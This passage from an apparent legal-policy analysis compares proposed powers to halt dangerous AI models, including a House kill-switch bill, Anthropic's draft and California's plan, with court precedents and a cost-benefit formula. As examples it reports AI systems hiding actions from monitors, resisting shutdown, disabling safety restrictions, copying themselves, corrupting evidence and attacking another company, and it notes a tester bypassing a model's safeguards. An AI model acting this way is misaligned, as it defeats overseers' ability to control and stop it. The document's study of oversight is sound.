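| **Compensation** | None | None among the governor's listed proposals | None reported |
| **Status** | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Recommendations published November 18, 2026 | Draft without a sponsor, which Anthropic has promised to revise |

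### What would count as an emergency

The House bill would let DHS act only after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering any system that "can cause catastrophic harm." Under the bill itself, if testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, DHS could not halt the model on that evidence alone, even if the company were about to release it.

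In other ways the trigger is very wide. Unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage can be an incident. So can a model hiding an action from a monitoring system, interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no one is harmed. One of the bill's examples is a model that changes a safety restriction without authorization. A coding agent that switches off such a restriction to finish a task might qualify, even if an engineer notices within minutes.

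DHS's response would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. For the coding agent, that might mean suspending one user's account and leaving the model running for everyone else. Because the definition of an incident is so broad, this limit would be the company's main protection against an excessive order.

The bill's definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack occurred during an internal evaluation, so it could argue that the exception applies. DHS could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which hacking another company does not. But the bill does not define "other structured testing." Congress could resolve this by ending the exception as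 soon as a model reaches systems outside the test.

Anthropic's draft would let a judge act before anyone was hurt, but only against much larger dangers. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Cimino said the thresholds came from existing California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them. California's SB 53, a transparency law, uses similar figures mainly to define the risks companies must assess and report. A threshold chosen for that purpose may be too high for deciding when to stop a model, since few people would want officials to wait while a model endangered forty lives.

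The word "imminent" may cause more trouble than the numbers. Mark Neely, a technology adviser in Sydney, argued that the draft's effect would depend on the meaning of that word, the definitions and the burden of proof (Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*). A model may have a dangerous ability for months before anyone misuses it, and officials will rarely know when an attacker is about to strike. A company could therefore admit that the danger was real but argue that it was not yet imminent.

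California's trigger is the least developed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers only to "an emergency." Johnson adds that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain systems that have gone awry. Requiring a refusal would make part of the trigger easy to check, because officials could show a court what they asked for and how the company replied. The company would also get a warning before any order, as Triangle Pharmanaturals did when the FDA asked it to recall its kratom voluntarily before ordering a recall. But officials would sometimes need to give a company only hours to respond, and legislators would still have to define a dangerous system.

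### Whether to wait for a judge

Supporters of letting officials order shutdowns mainly cite the need for speed. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation before any of these proposals existed, argued that setting standards and checking compliance may be too slow for unexpected dangers. It also argued that federal experts need legal authority to respond when a catastrophe is under way or about to happen. The group's president, Brad Carson, later praised the House bill as a "commonsense safeguard."

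Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, applied the argument to Anthropic's draft. He thought officials should take a dangerous model offline first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with advanced AI cannot be undone. He pointed out that the government had already done this with Fable 5 in June without a proper procedure, and he preferred a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court. He took the risk of abuse seriously, especially the risk that officials would threaten a shutdown to get what they wanted, but he thought Anthropic was putting its business interests first.

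Cimino replied to critics that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard." He accepted that the standard cannot be so high that nobody uses the power. Anthropic has obvious reasons to distrust officials after its year of disputes with the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, wrote that the draft clearly came from a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted.

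Cimino wanted courts to act as quickly on AI as they can on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz rejected the comparison because workplace dangers are ordinary risks, but noted that the workplace procedure can be fast. The Labor Department can ask a federal judge for a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The order can last at most five days, so the employer does not wait long to be heard. A judge on call could probably grant a similar order against an AI model within hours if the government had its evidence ready and the judge were allowed to rule before hearing the company.

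The government's burden of proof is a bigger obstacle. As Hashim describes the draft, Commerce would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

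Calvin's objection is fair, though the judge could not ignore that harm entirely, because an order would already require an imminent risk of catastrophe. It makes sense to weigh the harm to users and the public if, for example, hospitals depend on the model. It is harder to see why a developer's lost revenue should count once the judge has found that more than fifty people may soon be killed or badly hurt.

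Commerce might also struggle to get the evidence. Evaluators would grade each model every 180 days and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk to Commerce. But they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Mowshowitz thought the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If so, a lax evaluator could leave Commerce with no evidence to show the judge.

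The House bill's reporting deadline could delay emergency action. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. Unless DHS heard about the incident some other way, two weeks could pass before it even considered an order, far longer than a judge would need to issue a temporary one. Shortening the deadline to a day or two would speed up the process more than leaving out the judge.

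### How the company could answer

A company that received a DHS order would have 48 hours to petition the department to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. DHS would then have five days to decide, and a missed deadline would count as a refusal. Congress chose the opposite rule for food detentions, which end if the FDA does not decide an appeal in time. Under the House bill, a missed deadline would not allow a dangerous model to restart, but DHS could reject a petition without answering any of the company's arguments.

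The bill would require DHS to tell Congress what finding led to the order, but not to tell the company. Anthropic had complained about a similar lack of explanation in the June export order. A company that has to guess what it did wrong can say little in response within 48 hours. Requiring DHS to give its unclassified reasons with the order would add little delay, because the Secretary must already have made a finding.

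The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for that court to rule, and the court took more than six months to decide Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon's designation. A shutdown would have no end date, so a model could stay offline for the whole case unless DHS lifted the order or the judges suspended it. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and its records of what the model had been doing, so the model itself would survive and a court could examine the records.

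Under Anthropic's draft, a suspension would initially last 45 days. The government would have to return to court if it wanted more time, and the developer could use the 45 days to repair the model. But that is a long time to lose a major product, and Commerce lifted the June controls after only 18 days.

Under the proposal in California's report, a shutdown order would take effect at once and last until a court reviews it, while companies could contest other corrective orders before obeying them. This sensibly saves immediate action for the most urgent cases, but it could give officials a reason to choose the harsher order. An official who wants one dangerous feature disabled tonight could get a shutdown immediately but might have to wait weeks for the narrower fix. The House bill avoids this problem because DHS could order small restrictions as quickly as a full shutdown.

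In November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving the government power to block risky training. Before training starts, the government has more time for a hearing and could often hold one before acting, because companies usually plan their largest training runs well in advance and have no customers for a model they have not trained. There is less time once training is under way, because a partly trained model can already be capable. The Hugging Face attack involved an unreleased model, so officials cannot assume a model is harmless just because the public has no access to it.

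### Penalties, losses and overlapping powers

The House bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day for failing to maintain a working off switch, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. For the smallest covered company, the larger fine would be about fifteen times its daily revenue from those systems. The largest developers earn far more, so the fine would hurt them less. DHS could impose the fine only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but the company would not get a hearing before the shutdown itself.

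The penalties in Anthropic's draft are unsettled. The company based the draft on a policy framework it published in June, which called for fines that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026). Such fines would be harder for a large developer to treat as a cost of doing business.

The House bill would not compensate companies for a mistaken shutdown, and neither the governor's listed proposals nor published accounts of Anthropic's draft mention compensation. Customers could also lose money. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the concern that a shutdown would interrupt businesses that rely on a model. The bill partly addresses this by requiring DHS, when it writes its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.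 An earlier version would often be enough to keep a business running if it did not have the same flaw.

The proposals also conflict over who else could stop a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would bar every federal department, agency or official other than Commerce, acting through the court, from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. Read literally, the draft would rule out the DHS power in the House bill. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers, so Commerce might still issue an order like the one in June without going to a judge. That is a large gap if the aim is to have a judge check the government's evidence first.

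The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk, according to Hashim, which would rule out California's shutdown power. A state order could easily reach beyond the state, which strengthens the case for a single federal decision-maker. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and if either could not separate Californian users from others, it might have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did in June. But if only Commerce could suspend models, no state could step in if it failed to act.

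After the criticism, Cimino promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state law. He said states should keep an important role in regulating a developer's "capacity to shut down a model." That would let California require developers to be able to shut down their models, but the state might still lack the power to order a shutdown.

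## What the two cases suggest for halting a dangerous AI model

If a law let officials halt an AI model before giving the company a hearing, government lawyers would probably defend it by citing the Chicago poultry case and *Ewing*. In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the Supreme Court cited both as examples of seizures allowed before a hearing. It said such cases combined an important public interest, a special need for speed and an official acting under a narrowly drawn law. But neither case involved anything like software, and no known ruling applies either one to an order halting an AI model, so what they suggest for AI is a matter of inference.

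In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) considered a system in which companies would need a license to release advanced models. They thought a company would normally have a right to a hearing before losing its license, because in 1971 the Supreme Court required Georgia to hold one before suspending the licenses of uninsured drivers involved in accidents. But they cited the poultry case to argue that a court would probably let officials act before a hearing if a licensed model posed an imminent danger, since uncontrollable AI would be far more dangerous than diseased food.

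The size of an alleged danger does not show that the danger exists, or that there is no time for a hearing. Mark and Scher partly accept this, since they say the government would need evidence of an impending emergency. Ellison (2021), then a law student at Duke, took a stricter view, arguing that the president must give companies meaningful notice and a chance to respond before using emergency powers in ways that badly hurt their business.

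### Where the comparison favors a halt

Peckham largely let legislatures decide which dangers justify acting before a hearing, and Douglas let Congress decide how much harm a misleading label can do. A court that followed them would probably accept a law declaring that some AI dangers are too urgent for a prior hearing. Congress would not need to cite a past disaster, because Chicago's inspectors could destroy bad food before anyone had eaten it.

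Peckham also worried that suspect food would leave the warehouse while a hearing dragged on. This worry is stronger for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place, so a guard can't spot the theft as he would a missing barrel. No later ruling can bring back a copy that has spread across the internet. But a company that has spent heavily on training a secret model has little reason to leak it. The more likely risks are that thieves will steal the weights or that customers will keep misusing the model until the hearing is over. Officials can deal with both by suspending access and guarding the weights, so the worry justifies holding a model in place but not destroying it.

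The poultry company's complaint that destroying its goods would destroy the evidence is also easier to answer for AI. A company can switch a halted model back on, and experts for both sides can test the same weights. They would also need the exact safeguards, instructions and software tools that surrounded the model, and logs of what it had done. These records may not be fully reliable. Perez (2026), an Israeli law professor, warns in *The Law of Stop* that a capable AI agent can corrupt the evidence needed to decide whether to stop it. Even so, a court would usually have more to examine than it did after technicians mashed the two Chilean grapes.

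### Where the comparison breaks down

An inspector can often tell by sight and smell that poultry is rotten, but judging an AI model's danger often depends on a disputed forecast. In the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, both sides agreed that a tester had got past the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw could help make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said the flaw had revealed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about. Inspecting the model again could have confirmed that the flaw existed, but it could not have shown what attackers would manage to do with it.

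Some AI dangers are easier to observe. An order to halt the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 could have relied on an attack in progress, which is about as good evidence as the smell of rotten meat. But Perez notes that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later. Until then, officials would not have known whom to give the order to.

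An order against a model that might help someone build a biological weapon is closer to the Nutrilite case, because the harm depends on what people do with what they read. Douglas let Congress treat that sort of danger as seriously as rotten food. But in *Ewing* the officials' finding had no effect until the Justice Department sued, and the company could then contest it in court. *Ewing* is therefore weak support for an order from the Department of Homeland Security under the House bill, because that order would shut down a model without involving a prosecutor or judge.

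Chicago's ordinance is a closer match, since inspectors there could act on their own. But Peckham expected them to pay for any good food they destroyed, while federal officials today are largely immune from damages. If a federal law let an agency shut down a model without going to court, and provided no compensation for mistakes, the model's owner would have neither the judge involved in *Ewing* nor the damages available in the poultry case. Congress could avoid this by requiring the government to ask a judge for a quick temporary order, as it does for urgent workplace dangers.

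The amounts at stake also differ. Within minutes, a shutdown of a leading model could cost the developer and its customers as much as Nutrilite's distributor lost in the three months before it sued. Mark and Scher note that the Fifth Amendment may require the government to compensate a developer that has invested heavily in a model, but they leave the question open.

### Neither case creates a power to act

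In both cases, a law gave officials the power they used. In the poultry case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated Chicago's ordinance as in effect a state statute, because the state legislature had given the city the power to adopt it. Congress had written the multiple-seizure provision at issue in *Ewing*. Neither decision supports action by an agency without such a law, however urgent the danger.

This was a serious problem for the June export order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the Commerce Department's letter after Bloomberg published it. The letter cited the 2018 export law and a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The export rules cover sharing source code, the instructions that programmers write, with foreigners in the United States. They exclude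 sharing object code, the version a computer runs, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Users of Fable 5 see neither kind of code.

Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible on its face. But he pointed out that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. War on the Rocks reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the order went beyond every law that could support it. If a court agreed, the order would be unlawful even if the government proved that the model was dangerous.

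Mark and Scher concluded in 2025 that no agency had the power to license AI models and that Congress would have to grant it. Courts have grown less willing to find large new powers in old laws. According to Perez, President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI did not specify who could halt a model and expressly declined to authorize mandatory licensing.

### Four ways to halt a model

A halt order could suspend public access to a model, stop a training run, impound the weights or delete them. The two precedents support some of these measures much more strongly than others.

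Suspending access is the easiest measure to defend. It stops customers from misusing the model, and the company can restore access if officials were wrong. It can also be narrow. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) recommends blocking the specific dangerous behavior or limiting access to approved users, unless there is a credible risk of catastrophe. Mythos 5 first returned for only about 100 vetted American institutions. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported bypass. Commerce could have asked for both measures on June 12. Peckham's criticism of the officials who closed the whole Chicago warehouse also supports trying a narrow order first.

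An abrupt suspension can also be dangerous. Perez compares some AI systems to chemical plants, where a sudden shutdown can cause the leak that operators want to prevent. An agent halfway through transferring a hospital's records might do more damage if it stopped at once than if it finished or reversed the transfer. Officials should therefore be able to order a shutdown in stages.

Stopping a training run is harder to justify under the poultry case. Peckham called unfit food a nuisance if someone kept it for sale or if it was "in danger of being sold," and a company has nothing to sell while it is training a model. A legislature would have to rely on other dangers, such as theft of the partly trained weights or an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

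The company's right to a hearing might also be weaker at this stage. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to recognize a private interest in a model that does not exist yet, although they add that money already spent on it could create one. That seems too favorable to the government, because a developer that owns or rents thousands of computers loses something valuable when officials forbid it to use them, whether or not the model is finished. The loss is at least partly reversible, since developers save copies during training and can resume from the latest one. But they cannot recover the lost time, and competitors may use it to get ahead.

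Impounding weights is closest to the seizure of Nutrilite, since a court held the goods until the case ended. Marshals could seal the weights where they are, as the FDA does with detained food, which would avoid creating another copy for thieves to target. But they would have to find every backup and every copy in rented data centers. Sealing all of them would also prevent the company from fixing the problem. Rozenshtein raised a similar concern about the June order, because a ban on foreign staff could exclude researchers needed to repair the safeguards. An order could avoid this by letting the company work on one copy under supervision.

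Deleting a model's weights is the hardest measure to justify, although it most resembles destroying poultry. Peckham allowed the city to destroy food that could have stayed safely in a freezer, so a court that followed him closely might let Congress authorize deletion too. But weights do not rot, and storing them costs very little. A model's lawful uses could be worth billions of dollars, while bad food has little value left. Deletion would also destroy the best evidence of whether officials were right.

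Deleting copies is easier to justify when nobody can secure them, as with a stolen copy on a criminal's server or copies that a model has made of itself. Officials could delete these and still keep one sealed copy for the hearing.

### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it without the developer's help. An order to the developer would not stop people who already have a copy. *Ewing* seems to offer a solution, because it let officials seize the same product in many places before any court had ruled.

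The comparison with AI models is limited. Nutrilite came from one source, and each package that marshals seized left one fewer for customers to buy, whereas seizing one copy of a model's weights does not stop someone else from downloading another. The suits would also be harder to manage, because the right to combine seizure suits, on which Douglas relied, applies only when they involve the same claimant. Thousands of people with copies of a model would be separate claimants, and American courts could not reach most copies held abroad.

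Multiple seizures could still work against a few large targets. Many people use downloadable models through hosting companies and rented computers, and officials could act against those services in several places at once. Perez proposes an emergency power over this infrastructure, along with a duty on companies to keep every part of an AI system stoppable. These measures would slow down casual users but wouldn't stop a determined attacker with his own computers, so most of the burden would fall on people who obey the law. If a model is too dangerous for the public to have, officials need to act before the developer publishes the weights.

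A lack of legal power is only part of the problem. Perez had two language models classify recorded incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 of them for analysis. In about 80 percent of these, nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, what was missing for deepfakes, fraud and similar harms was mostly legal authority. For physical harms and AI agents, it was mostly the technical means to stop the system, which a broader reading of *Ewing* would not supply.

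### The free-speech objection

Douglas did not discuss free speech in *Ewing*, although the whole dispute was about a booklet. Courts now require officials to meet stricter rules before taking books and films out of circulation, and AI companies could argue that the same rules protect their models.

The leading case began in March 1984, when prosecutors asked a judge to seize three adult bookstores in Fort Wayne, Indiana, under a racketeering law, citing thirty-nine convictions for selling obscene publications there. The judge heard only the government's side and found probable cause. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the sheriff padlocked the stores, and officers removed their contents a few days later. No court ever set a date for the racketeering trial.

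In *Fort Wayne Books v. Indiana* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional. Justice Byron White wrote that officials with probable cause may keep one copy of a book or film as evidence, but cannot take it out of circulation completely until a court has heard both sides and found it obscene. The rule applied even though Indiana called the offense racketeering, because the state was plainly trying to stop the sale of obscene material.

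Officials cannot avoid this rule by storing the books instead of burning them. In *A Quantity of Books v. Kansas* (1964), a sheriff had impounded copies of certain books until a hearing could take place, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that too. But the Court said in 1973 that there is no absolute right to a hearing before every seizure of allegedly obscene material. *4447 Corp. v. Goldsmith*, an earlier ruling in the Fort Wayne dispute, quotes that passage.

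If a court applied these rules to AI, officials could copy a model's weights for testing but could not take the model offline for everyone until the company had a chance to respond in court. That result would be nearly the opposite of the one in *Ewing*. The outcome would depend on whether models or their outputs count as protected expression, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that language models deserve First Amendment protection because people need access to such tools to express themselves freely. In disputes over encryption software in the 1990s, EFF helped persuade courts that computer code can be speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably also protects what people write with a model's help, partly because it protects the right to read and listen. They would extend that protection to training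 algorithms, since engineers write and discuss them.

They would not extend speech protection to model weights, because nobody reads trillions of numbers or uses them to express an idea to another person. They compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect in a 1999 encryption case that no longer binds other courts. They add that courts have upheld limits on software because of what it does, including recent limits on code for making untraceable guns.

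Mark and Scher are probably right that weights are not speech in themselves. But neither is a printing press, and officials who seized a newspaper's presses would clearly be restricting what it could publish. Millions of people use general models to write, read and look things up, so an order that takes such a model away from all its users affects their expression.

The government could more easily defend an order based on what a model does than one based on what it says. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close an adult bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed, but warned that the case would be different if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a store over its books. By analogy, officials could more easily halt a model for breaking into computers than for giving answers they disliked.

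Instructions for making a biological weapon fall between these examples, because the dangerous thing is text. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a ban on such answers as a restriction on content, which the government can defend only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. They think the government could meet that test, because in 2010 the Supreme Court let it forbid even training terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully. A filter that blocked only the dangerous instructions would be easier to defend than a shutdown, since users could still get everything else.

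Courts may still allow a brief shutdown before a hearing when nothing narrower would work, because a dangerous model, unlike an obscene film, might kill thousands of people if it stayed available for another week. The Supreme Court set a high standard in 1971, when it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. As Mark and Scher describe it, the government had to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage. For licensing systems that affect speech, they say, courts look for clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and the government must justify a refusal. The June order would have done badly by these standards. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objected that officials had used criteria the public had never seen, in a closed process.

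### When halting first is worth the cost

Suppose officials conclude that a model is helping criminals attack computer networks and must decide whether to halt it before the hearing. Let p be the probability that they are right. Let h be the expected harm per day if they are right and the model stays online, minus the value of its lawful uses. Let c be the loss per day to the company and its customers if the officials are wrong and the model goes offline. Halting first is better when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c. Courts weigh similar things under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, but without numbers.

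Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10 percent chance that the officials are right. The model would cause $500 million in harm a day if they are right, and a mistaken halt would cost $20 million a day. Each day of the halt then prevents an expected $50 million in harm at an expected cost of $18 million, so they should halt the model before holding a hearing. The break-even probability is c ÷ (h + c), or about 4 percent. Officials rarely know p precisely, but they may be able to say whether it is above 4 percent.

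| Situation | p | h per day | c per day | p × h | (1 − p) × c | Halt first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 10% | $500 million | $20 million | $50 million | $18 million | Yes |
| Weaker evidence | 2% | $500 million | $20 million | $10 million | $19.6 million | No |
| Weaker evidence, but a risk of irreversible harm | 2% | $1.5 billion | $20 million | $30 million | $19.6 million | Yes |
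| Most criminals can switch to another model | 10% | $50 million | $20 million | $5 million | $18 million | No |
| Customers start leaving for good | 10% | $500 million | $80 million | $50 million | $72 million | No |

The third row adds a 1 percent chance each day of a $100 billion loss that nobody could undo, if the officials are right. This adds $1 billion to h, so a halt makes sense even on evidence that would otherwise be too weak. The fourth row reflects Anthropic's objection in June, since a halt prevents little harm if criminals can use another company's model.

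A slower hearing does not change the comparison as long as h and c stay the same each day, because both sides grow in proportion to the delay. But a mistaken halt would cost $100 million if the hearing took five days and $1.8 billion if it took ninety.

In practice, c is likely to rise as customers sign contracts with competitors. Suppose it jumps from $20 million to $80 million a day after ten days. The halt has an expected benefit of $32 million a day until then and an expected loss of $22 million a day afterward. The accumulated losses would cancel out the earlier benefit during the twenty-fifth day. A hearing within five days, like the FDA's for detained food, would end a mistaken halt long before that.

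The risk of an irreversible loss can also weaken the government's case. If a model's weights are worth $5 billion and there is a 90 percent chance that the officials are wrong, deleting the weights has an expected cost of $4.5 billion. Deletion brings no extra benefit if keeping a sealed copy would be just as safe.

When the possible harm is very large, the formula can justify a halt on uncomfortably weak evidence. In the third row, officials should halt the model even though they would be wrong forty-nine times out of fifty. A one-in-fifty chance of being right is far below probable cause, and a company could reasonably object to losing its product on that basis. Officials could also justify almost any halt by imagining a large enough disaster, so someone outside the agency should check their estimates.

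The same figures support compensating the company. Paying in full for mistaken halts would cost an expected $19.6 million a day, less than the $30 million in harm that the halt prevents. Whenever halting passes this test, the public would be better off even after paying for the mistakes, although the benefit would be attacks that never happened and the Treasury would still have to find the money.
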